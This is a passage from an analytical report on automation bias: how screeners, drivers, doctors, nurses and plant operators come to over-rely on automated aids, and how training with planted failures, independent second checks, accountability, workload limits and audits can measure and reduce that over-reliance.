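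Screeners can sometimes identify planted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images from one airport. The screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay in plain view on a purse. They judged 65 per cent of images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8 per cent of images of bags.

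The effect on scores seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search these images. Items lying at an odd angle to the rest of the contents were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would miss 12.8 per cent of planted items instead of 11.7 per cent. That estimate doesn't cover guns left in plain view, so scores may be inflated by more than this. Planted items would be more realistic if the software put more of them in moderately full bags, but it should still put some in trays, or screeners may learn to ignore trays.

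### Planting the automation's own errors

The X-ray machines that Buser and colleagues studied did not detect explosives automatically, so the results concern rare threats rather than reliance on automation. Suppose a newer machine draws boxes around suspicious objects. If the software inserts an image of a bomb and the machine marks it, a screener who looks only at the boxes will find it. To measure reliance, the airport also has to insert images of bombs that the machine leaves unmarked, and to draw boxes around harmless objects.

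The same principle applies to a pharmacist who checks a computer's doses or an operator who watches an automatic controller, but a missed test could do more harm in these jobs. A hospital that plants a wrong dose needs software that stops the order if the pharmacist accepts it. A factory that sends a defective part down the line must be able to recover it. In a chemical plant, an operator who believes a planted reading may shut a real valve, so the test system must intercept the command. A colleague who can see the true readings must also be ready to end the test if a real fault develops.

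## Training with failures and practice without the automation

The planted errors that test whether people check the automation during a shift can also be used in training sessions to teach them to check. Employers also use "training" to mean telling people what the automation cannot do, and having them practise the task without it. Information changes what people know, experience of failures may change how often they check, and unaided practice maintains the skill they need when the automation stops. A nurse who knows that a pump can be wrong and can work out the dose by hand may still not check the pump.

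### Manuals, warnings and product names

Carmakers explain the limits of partial automation in manuals and warnings, but their advertising and product names may suggest otherwise. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 owners who regularly used the automation, roughly 200 for each of three systems.

| System | Owners comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving | Hands on the wheel |
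|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 53% | Not required for long periods |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% | Required |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 12% | Required |

IIHS thinks design and marketing probably contributed to the differences. Commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. The name "Autopilot" recalls the systems in airliners, while "Assist" suggests help for a driver.

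Both systems required hands on the wheel, so hands-free driving cannot explain why Autopilot owners were so much more comfortable than ProPILOT Assist owners. The names may not explain it either, because the systems and their owners differed in other ways. ProPILOT Assist let drivers adjust the steering without switching off the lane centring, whereas Autopilot's lane centring switched off when they steered. Most Autopilot owners were men and a quarter were under 35, while ProPILOT Assist had about as many female owners as male ones and a more even spread of ages. To isolate the effect of a name, researchers could lend the same car under two different names to randomly chosen drivers and compare how much they watched the road.

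At the March 2026 hearing on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said carmakers were marketing a convenience as a safety improvement. According to WDBO, she showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to children in the back. The commercial contradicts the instruction to watch the road, which is a good reason to withdraw it but not evidence that it contributed to either crash.

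Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice-chair, objected that carmakers disclose their systems' trouble with stationary objects only in the owner's manual, which many people do not read in full. Even drivers who read all of Ford's manual would not have learned that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when their own car was travelling above 65 mph.

A driver who has read an accurate warning still has to remember it months later and recognise the situation it describes. Many owners in the IIHS survey had already had to take over suddenly because the car did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they weren't supposed to do. After such an incident, drivers have seen that the automation can fail, but if it ended safely, some may also conclude that they can always recover in time.

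Explaining the purpose of safeguards seems to make them more acceptable. About 40 per cent of the Super Cruise and Autopilot owners said that their system had switched off and would not restart, though some of them confused a temporary suspension with a lockout. A slim majority of those who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. But after the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most owners agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer.

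Telling people about possible failures also affects how they react when one occurs. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that drivers trusted an automated car less after a malfunction or a request to take over, and regained that trust as they drove on without errors. Clear information before the drive prevented this drop. The result is about trust and doesn't show that informed drivers watched the road more.

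Some evidence suggests that instruction also improves performance. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, describes a flight-simulation study in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system's output performed better than a control group. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but the two findings can both be true, because instruction may reduce errors without eliminating them.

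### AI-literacy courses for doctors

A course can explain a system's limits in more depth than a manual. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested 44 physicians with planted errors in a language model's recommendations. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what such models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose whether to consult the recommendations.

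| | Recommendations without planted errors | Errors planted in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group had no planted error. If both groups of physicians did equally well on the cases without errors, then in the other half the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by about 23 percentage points and the share of correct diagnoses by about 29 points.

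Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. But the trial cannot show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 29 points, or they might have lost 50. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge on 72 physicians who had all received AI training, so it cannot isolate the effect of training either. Measuring that effect would require a trial that randomly assigned physicians to the course or a waiting list, then gave both groups the same wrong advice.

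Another recent study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), does not supply the missing comparison, because it compares clinicians by medical training and none of them had any formal education in AI. In the study, 21 clinicians each reviewed four children's records and said whether they would refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, software highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. Clinicians who had completed their medical training, whom the abstract calls "trained clinicians", resisted wrong suggestions better than trainees did.

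| Correct decisions | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |
| Still in training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |

The study is weak evidence that clinical experience protects people against wrong advice. Only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, and in six of them the record also contained a sentence that gave away the diagnosis, which the researchers had left in by mistake. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI-literacy training, which may be sensible, but their data provide no evidence about such courses.

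Some medical schools are adding practice to lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits and then did an exercise with a chatbot. An exercise like this is most likely to teach students to check the chatbot's answers if the chatbot makes errors and someone shows them which ones they missed.

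### Letting people experience failures

A research group in Berlin tested that idea with a simulated process plant, a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within limits. When something breaks, a decision aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends how to deal with it. Operators can check the aid by clicking on gauges and graphs, which then stay visible for 10 seconds.

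Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported in 2006 that trainees who had been given wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that the diagnostic aid could fail. But the first group did not look at the gauges more often while the aid reported no fault. They had apparently learned to check the aid's diagnoses, but not to check whether it had missed a fault.

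In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tried the reverse with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. All the students practised finding and managing faults by hand, learned that the aid could fail and were warned to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. They had to write down every fault, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last fault.

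| | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The large difference at the first missed alarm is good evidence that experience has an effect beyond that of a warning, although the groups were small (8 of 10 people in one against 2 of 11 in the other, judging by the percentages). Every group received a warning, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings are useless.

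The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm, probably because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first. Training lets people experience a first missed alarm where it does no harm, whereas in a real plant it might cause an accident.

### Whether the lesson carries over

Experience of missed alarms did not protect the students against the wrong diagnosis. The aid had already missed two faults in the test when it gave that diagnosis, so even students who had met no failures in training had reason to doubt it. About three-quarters of all participants still followed its advice. Students who overlooked faults when the aid raised no alarm were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis.

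The two Berlin experiments had consistent results. Trainees learned to check diagnoses after experiencing wrong ones, and to watch the gauges after experiencing missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues note that Muir and Moray found the opposite in 1996, when distrust of one function spread to others. The Berlin results also come from small groups of trainees using the same simulation.

It is useful for operators to judge an aid's functions somewhat separately. If its alarms are poor but its diagnoses are excellent, an operator who doubts everything will waste time and may reject good advice. But a trainer can't count on demonstrating one failure to make people generally watchful. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the automation performs.

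### Whether it lasts

A single failure can change how people check an automated aid for at least two hours afterwards. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students use a version of the same simulation. Half received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end.

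Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. The gap remained throughout the session, although the students' trust in the aid gradually recovered. A trainer who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the early failure was fading.

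The effect on commission errors is less certain.

| Followed the wrong diagnosis at the end | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Over both periods, 9 of 44 students who had not experienced an earlier automation failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 who had. Reichenbach and colleagues report this difference as significant, but with only 11 errors in total, it is only just significant on an exact test. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shorter sessions; after 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The experiment supports a lasting effect on checking, but it can't show that people would still catch errors after months of correct advice.

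Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed, four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. A trainer who only counted clicks would have concluded that five of them had checked properly. It is better to ask trainees what a reading showed and whether it fitted the diagnosis.

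All 88 students had passed a test of finding faults by hand before the experiment, so those who followed the wrong diagnosis had shown that they could diagnose faults without the aid. People need this skill to catch some errors, but having it doesn't ensure that they use it.

### Keeping up the skill to work unaided

People need skill most when they take over a problem the automation cannot solve. Bainbridge argued that someone who takes over an industrial process should be more skilled and less busy than average, because the process is probably behaving abnormally and needs unusual actions. An operator who is out of practice may also misjudge an adjustment and have to correct it, which adds to the work.

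Running a plant by hand when nothing has gone wrong gives operators practice in manual control, but not in diagnosing faults or devising responses. Bainbridge observed that operators who learn to control a plant themselves build up knowledge of how it behaves and use that knowledge to generate strategies. Unaided practice should include faults that require this kind of reasoning, which for most plants means using a simulator.

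The most direct recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into bowel cancer, and a standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

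| Examinations without AI | Before AI came into routine use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences. The 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation.

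The study still does not establish that using AI made the doctors less skilled. It had no comparison group of centres that continued without AI, so a seasonal change or a trend over time could have caused part of the fall in detection. The patients may also have differed, because the examinations that doctors do without AI may not be typical once a centre has it. If those patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would fall even if the doctors were as good as before.

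Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully rather than become worse at recognising adenomas. Recorded examinations could help to show which happened. If doctors found as many adenomas as before when they knew they were being tested, the problem would be effort or attention in daily work, and more practice would be the wrong remedy.

Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. The Polish result is a good reason to monitor unaided detection, but it is not yet a reliable estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

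A hospital also has to weigh a possible drop in detection when AI is off against the gain when it is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, computer-aided detection raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in one and from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in the other. If AI raises detection by 8.8 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, total detection improves as long as doctors use AI in more than about 40 per cent of examinations. With the larger gain of 14.4 points, the threshold is about 30 per cent.

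The same figures are a reason not to switch the AI off for practice on real patients. If a hospital switched it off in one examination in ten, doctors would find adenomas in about one fewer patient per 100. If the AI were otherwise unavailable in 2 examinations per 100, and the practice fully restored the lost 6 points in those, doctors would find adenomas in only about 0.1 more patients per 100. Practice would be more valuable if unaided skill also helps doctors notice adenomas that the AI misses, as it may, but they could practise on recorded examinations without depriving patients of the AI's help.

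The balance is different where operators can practise in a simulator or must often work unaided. Operators can also practise by doing an automated task manually for part of a shift, provided that a mistake then can do little harm.

### A training plan

The Berlin experiments suggest that operators need to train with failures of each automated function. At a chemical plant where software raises alarms, diagnoses faults and controls tank levels, for example, training would include failures of all three functions.

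| Function | Failure in the simulator | What the operator should practise |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A tank keeps filling but no alarm sounds | Looking at the gauges between alarms |
| Diagnosis | The software blames a pump, although a flow reading points to a blocked valve | Opening the reading that distinguishes the two faults and saying what it shows |
| Control | The controller stops during an upset | Finding the cause and steadying the plant by hand |

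The plant could begin with a half-day session of 30 faults, of which the software mishandles six, two for each function. Bahner and colleagues used the same failure rate in training, one in five, and at their pace 30 faults would take three hours. The operators write down each fault they find, and after every ten faults the trainer shows them what they missed. The tank, the pump and the timing should vary, or operators may learn only that the alarm on tank 4 is unreliable.

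The software diagnoses the other 24 faults correctly, so the trainer can check for underreliance by counting how often operators reject those diagnoses.

Refresher sessions should resemble work more closely. Every three months, each operator could spend an hour in the simulator with software that works correctly for most of the session and then fails once. Operators wouldn't know which function would fail or when. After noticing the failure, they would recover the plant without the software, so they would also practise working unaided. The half-day and four refreshers would take about 320 operator-hours in the first year.

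The three-month interval is a guess, because the Berlin experiments lasted only hours. The plant can refine it by recording which readings operators open during ordinary work before they accept a diagnosis. Every diagnosis provides data, so a decline in checking should show up long before there are enough failures to count. If operators open 95 per cent of the necessary readings after training and 80 per cent two months later, the next session should come sooner.

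The plant could test the training by randomly choosing 20 operators to train first, while the other 20 receive only the written warnings. A month later, all 40 would get a long run of correct outputs followed by a failure that neither group had practised. The plant would then train the second group.

Twenty operators in each group are enough to detect an effect as large as the one Bahner and colleagues found, where 80 per cent of one group and 18 per cent of the other overlooked the first missed alarm. Reichenbach and colleagues found a smaller effect on commission errors, which fell from 20.5 to 4.5 per cent. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 66 operators in each group, so several plants would have to pool their results.

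The comparison shows whether training helps, but not whether the operators are now good enough. To test that, the plant could give each of the 40 trained operators one more unfamiliar failure. If all of them catch it, the plant can be 95 per cent confident that operators miss no more than about 7 per cent of such failures. If they catch the practised failures but miss the unfamiliar one, further drills on the same list are unlikely to help. The trainer should then add new kinds of failure, and the plant should give the missed one its own alarm.

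## Accountability, second checkers and workload

Even a well-trained operator may skip a check if nobody will ask about it, if a colleague is also responsible for it, or if other work is waiting. The employer sets these conditions and can change them without altering the automation.

### Being answerable for accuracy

People who feel that an automated aid has taken over some of their responsibility tend to make more errors with it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flight in which students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. An aid signalled when to respond. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, yet on average they followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility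 followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce (0.44). They were asked about responsibility after the session, so the correlations don't show that the feeling caused the errors.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students on a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An employer therefore has to choose what operators are accountable for, because an operator who answers only for response times has a reason to follow the aid immediately.

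A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent, but not when the students were held accountable. Both aids were wrong far more often than most aids that professionals use.

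The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that making pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The pilots may already have felt answerable for a safe flight, so the experimenters' instructions may have added little. Pilots in the study who said they felt accountable did better, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that both students and commercial pilots who felt this way verified the automation more and made fewer errors. But this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, notes that there is little research on its role in work with technology.

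Blaming people after an accident is a different measure. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 500 uses, and one in 20 of those errors harms a patient if the doctor follows it. A doctor who never checks will harm a patient about once in 10,000 uses, which is once in 500 working days at 20 uses a day. She could skip checks for about two years before anyone blamed her. A careful colleague could be blamed for an error that nobody could have noticed.

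A doctor has a reason to check the evidence for every decision if she knows that a senior colleague will pick one at random each week and ask what evidence she looked at. The colleague asks this whether the patient did well or badly. But blame may make people hide errors, or follow the computer's advice because a decision that agrees with it is easier to defend.

### Why two people miss the same error

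Many employers add a second checker. Suppose each of two people misses 20 per cent of errors. If they err independently, they both miss the same error 4 per cent of the time. If the second simply follows the first in half the cases, the share they both miss is

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12, or 12 per cent.

The second checker still helps, but three times as many errors get through as the simple multiplication suggests.

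Two people who see the same automated output rarely err independently. If software identifies a pump as the cause of a fault when the real cause is a blocked valve, both operators have the same reason to look at the pump. The second may also take the first's agreement as further evidence, although the first was only repeating the software's diagnosis.

People may also check less because they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. If sharing the task raised each person's miss rate from 20 to 45 per cent, then even if their misses were independent, the pair would miss about 20 per cent of errors, as many as one person checking alone.

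Experiments suggest that this can happen. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped to watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly in omission errors (missing events that the aid did not announce) or commission errors (following its wrong instructions). On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the published account, also reports that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

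In a parallel simulation published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews of professional pilots still made both kinds of error. No pilots flew alone for comparison, so the simulation can't show how much a second pilot helps.

Two experiments measured checking as well as errors. In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people carry out three tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. Participants who believed a crewmate was also monitoring the automation cross-checked it significantly less than those who worked alone. The combined checks of two crewmates did not significantly exceed those of one person working alone, though a study this small could miss a modest gain.

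*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) then tested individual feedback as a remedy. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than one person. People who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as those working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did. This is the best evidence here that accountability can make a second checker worth having. An employer could apply it by recording each person's checks separately instead of asking for two signatures on one form.

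### When the first checker is a machine

An inspector who works after a machine is also a second checker. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half saw boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot correctly marked 91 of the 96 defects and missed five, all in the last quarter of the session.

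| On the five defects that the robot missed | Working alone | Working after the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, on average | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Share missed | 16% | 34% |

Students in both groups uncovered almost all of each board and said they had tried hard. Those working after the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them, so a supervisor who only checked that they had inspected every board would have found nothing wrong.

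The robot was still useful. If students who accepted its correct marks missed 1.7 of the 96 defects, they did far better than a person working alone, who would miss about 15 at the same 16 per cent rate. But a manager who multiplied the robot's miss rate by the rate for a person alone would expect 0.8 missed defects, about half of the 1.7.

### Keeping the second check independent

Hiding the first checker's answer from the second prevents copying. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for a rare letter, a task that resembled reading mammograms. Pairs found 71 per cent of the targets when the second inspector did not see the first one's marks, compared with 40 per cent for people working alone. Two independent people with the solo detection rate would find about 64 per cent, so there was no sign that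 sharing the task reduced their effort. The pairs also raised more false alarms.

In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. When the partner's marks stopped appearing, the second inspectors found 3.1 of nine targets, about the same as the 3.2 that people working alone found, so seeing the marks did no clear harm to detection. But in earlier experiments on quality control in a chemical plant, which Cymek summarises, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's verdicts cut their own checking substantially. Those participants had two other tasks to do at the same time, which may explain the difference.

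Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine, but the second check is seldom independent. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of required double checks, but only about 1 per cent were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of opioid administration, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven double-check steps.

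These nurses were checking each other rather than a computer, and the findings don't show that independent double checks fail. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent.

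The second pharmacist should work out the dose from the patient's record before seeing the software's recommendation or the first pharmacist's answer, so that the check is independent of both. A hospital can test this independence by planting errors. If each pharmacist misses 20 of 100 planted errors and their checks are independent, both should miss the same error about four times. If both miss 12, it is as if the second pharmacist copied the first one's answer half the time, and the second check catches eight of the first pharmacist's missed errors instead of the expected 16.

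### Too much to do

Busy people have less time to check automated advice. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* states that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, lists time pressure among the reasons clinicians accept wrong suggestions from AI. Neither paper estimates how many more errors a doctor will accept for each additional patient, which a hospital would need to know to set staffing levels.

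High workload also makes each check more likely to delay other work. On a busy night, half a minute spent checking a pump may delay another patient's treatment. A nurse who skips the check may be making a reasonable choice in a situation the hospital created, and telling her to be less complacent won't give her more time.

An automated aid may not free people to take on more work. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid found the work no easier than students without it, and tracked the target no better. They responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. But they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while the others missed 0.2. An employer should therefore measure whether an aid has reduced the workload before cutting staff or adding duties.

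A supervisor whose average workload is manageable can still face two tasks that need close attention at once. Suppose one person ashore supervises several ships that steer themselves, and each ship needs close attention 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With three ships, two or more need attention at once about 3 per cent of the time. With six ships, this happens about four times as often, or 11 per cent of the time. Bad weather would make these conflicts more common because ships in the same waters would need help together. The company should set the number of ships by how often such conflicts arise and who can take over the second ship, instead of by the supervisor's average workload.

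Alarms also take up time that operators could spend checking. Suppose a plant operator receives 40 alarms an hour and spends a minute on each. That leaves 20 minutes, enough for two ten-minute rounds of the gauges. If engineers cut the rate to ten an hour by merging duplicate alarms and removing those that require no action, the operator has time for five rounds.

The lower alarm rate would not show that operators rely less on the alarms. They might use the extra time for paperwork, or take the silence as a sign that the gauges need less attention. To measure reliance before and after the redesign, the plant could record which gauges operators open while no alarm is sounding, and test whether they notice a deliberately introduced fault that triggers no alarm.

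### When targets cancel the rule to check

A rule that requires checks has no effect if people can't follow it and still meet their targets. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that nurses met a requirement for two signatures with token checks. They lacked the staff and time for independent checks. Some also thought it was pointless to recheck a familiar medicine, and one nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

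Suppose two nurses each have 30 doses to give in a two-hour round. Giving a dose takes 3 minutes, and independently checking a colleague's dose takes 2. Each nurse needs 150 minutes, 90 to give her own doses and 60 to check her colleague's, but has only 120. If both nurses finish on time, they can properly check only half of the doses. If a manager insists on a signature for every check, the nurses will probably sign for some they haven't done, and the manager will no longer be able to tell which checks took place. The hospital could instead require checks for only the 15 riskiest doses on each nurse's list, allow another half-hour, or bring in a third nurse.

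A manager who tracks only the number of cases completed can see an improvement while staff become worse at detecting errors. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher's commentary in Tech Policy Press, reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors.

People who doubt the automation also need authority to slow or stop the work. Suppose an operator's suspicion is right one time in 20, a stop costs £2,000 and a fault that gets through costs £100,000. Stopping avoids an expected loss of £5,000, so it is worthwhile even though nothing will be wrong in 19 stops out of 20. If a manager criticises the operator for each of those 19 stops, the operator will soon give up using that authority.

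In practice, this means the operator can stop without first asking permission, and the manager then reduces the day's target by the lost output. The operator also needs a safe way to stop. A packing line can halt, but a chemical reactor may need to run at a reduced rate, and a nurse who withholds a doubtful dose needs a pharmacist who will answer the phone at night. An employer can test the arrangement by planting a doubtful output on a busy shift and seeing whether anyone stops.

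## Auditing reliance once the system is in use

A planted error shows how people behaved on one shift. To find out how they use the automation from month to month, an employer has to audit the records of ordinary work. A log of what the software recommended and whether the user accepted it isn't enough, because it doesn't record whether the recommendation was right.

### What to record

An auditor needs five kinds of record for each case.

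| Record | On a ward | In a car with partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| State of the automation | Software version, and whether the aid was working | Whether steering and speed control were on, off or unavailable |
| Output | The recommended drug and dose | Steering and braking commands, and which vehicles the car had detected |
| Alerts | Warnings, with their times | Attention reminders and collision warnings, with their times |
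| What the user did | Which evidence they opened, and whether they accepted or changed the dose | Gaze, hands, steering and braking |
| What was true | A later blood test, or a pharmacist's independent review | Whether a stationary vehicle stood in the lane |

The auditor uses the last row to sort the outputs into right and wrong, then counts how many of the wrong ones the user followed. Where a person supervises automation instead of receiving advice from it, the auditor counts how many of the automation's failures the person noticed in time. The records of state and alerts help to exclude errors that nobody could have caught, for example because a warning came too late. The record of what the user opened shows whether they checked.

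The two Fords that crashed in 2024 while using BlueCruise lacked several of these records. According to the NTSB, the module that stores BlueCruise data saved nothing about the San Antonio crash. The module in the Philadelphia car worked, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last 2 seconds before an impact. Neither car recorded the status of the speed-assistance function. The police could not have found out whether BlueCruise was on without Ford's help, and Ford needed a special tool from the driver monitoring system's supplier to read that system's data.

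US rules do not require cars to record any of this. In 2024 the regulator increased the time a car's crash recorder must cover from 5 to 20 seconds, but added no requirements about automation. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of all their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In letters of April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked for a US rule requiring new cars with partial automation to record whether the system was available and engaged, whether it had rejected an attempt to switch it on, what alerts it gave and which components had faults.

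Such a rule would help investigators explain crashes but wouldn't measure reliance, because a recorder that saves data only after a crash keeps no data on drivers who noticed the same failure and braked.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

Suppose the doctors on each of two wards receive 1,000 recommendations from the same aid. On each ward, 30 recommendations are wrong, and the doctors accept 950 of the 1,000.

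| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 of 30 (67%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 40 of 970 (4%) | 25 of 970 (3%) |

Doctors on ward A follow wrong advice four times as often as those on ward B, yet the two wards have the same acceptance rate. Doctors on each ward rejected 50 recommendations, which could have included all 30 of the wrong ones, none of them or any number in between, so the acceptance rate alone can't show how often they followed wrong advice.

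Changes in the acceptance rate are just as ambiguous. If the rate rises from 95 to 97 per cent, the aid may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. A manager cannot fix the problem by setting a target either. If the hospital required doctors to reject at least 5 per cent of recommendations, as evidence that they were thinking for themselves, they would have to reject at least 20 correct recommendations in every 1,000.

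### Finding the wrong advice that people accepted

The errors that matter are among the 950 accepted recommendations, so the auditor has to look there. A specialist can review a random sample of them, working from the patient's record without seeing the recommendation or the doctor's decision.

A small sample can easily miss the problem. If the specialist reviews 100 accepted recommendations from one ward, the chance that the sample contains no errors is 11 per cent for ward A and 57 per cent for ward B. A hospital that found no errors in 100 cases would therefore have learned little about which kind of ward it had.

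Suppose the specialist instead reviews 300 accepted recommendations from each ward and all 50 rejected ones. On ward A, the specialist would probably find six errors among the accepted cases and ten among the rejected. Scaling up from the sample gives about 19 accepted errors, so the doctors accepted about 19 of 29 wrong recommendations, or 66 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the true share is roughly between 47 and 79 per cent. On ward B, two errors among the accepted cases and 25 among the rejected would give a range of roughly 7 to 44 per cent. The two ranges are just far enough apart to distinguish the wards. At ten minutes a case, the reviews would take nearly 60 hours per ward.

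The hospital can save time by reviewing a larger share of the cases where errors are likely, such as high doses or recommendations that a second program disputes. It must still review some of the others, and weight each group by its size when it calculates the overall rate.

Reviewing accepted cases shows how much wrong advice doctors followed, but not how much of it they could have caught. The hospital can estimate this through unaided re-reading, in which the doctors judge a sample of their old cases again, weeks later, without the aid. Suppose the doctors on ward A re-read the 30 cases in which the aid was wrong and get 18 of them right. If they had accepted the wrong advice in nine of those 18, the overreliance rate is 50 per cent, rather than the 67 per cent found by counting all 20 accepted errors out of 30. The doctors would probably have made the other 11 errors anyway, and the hospital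 needs a better aid or more expert doctors to prevent those.

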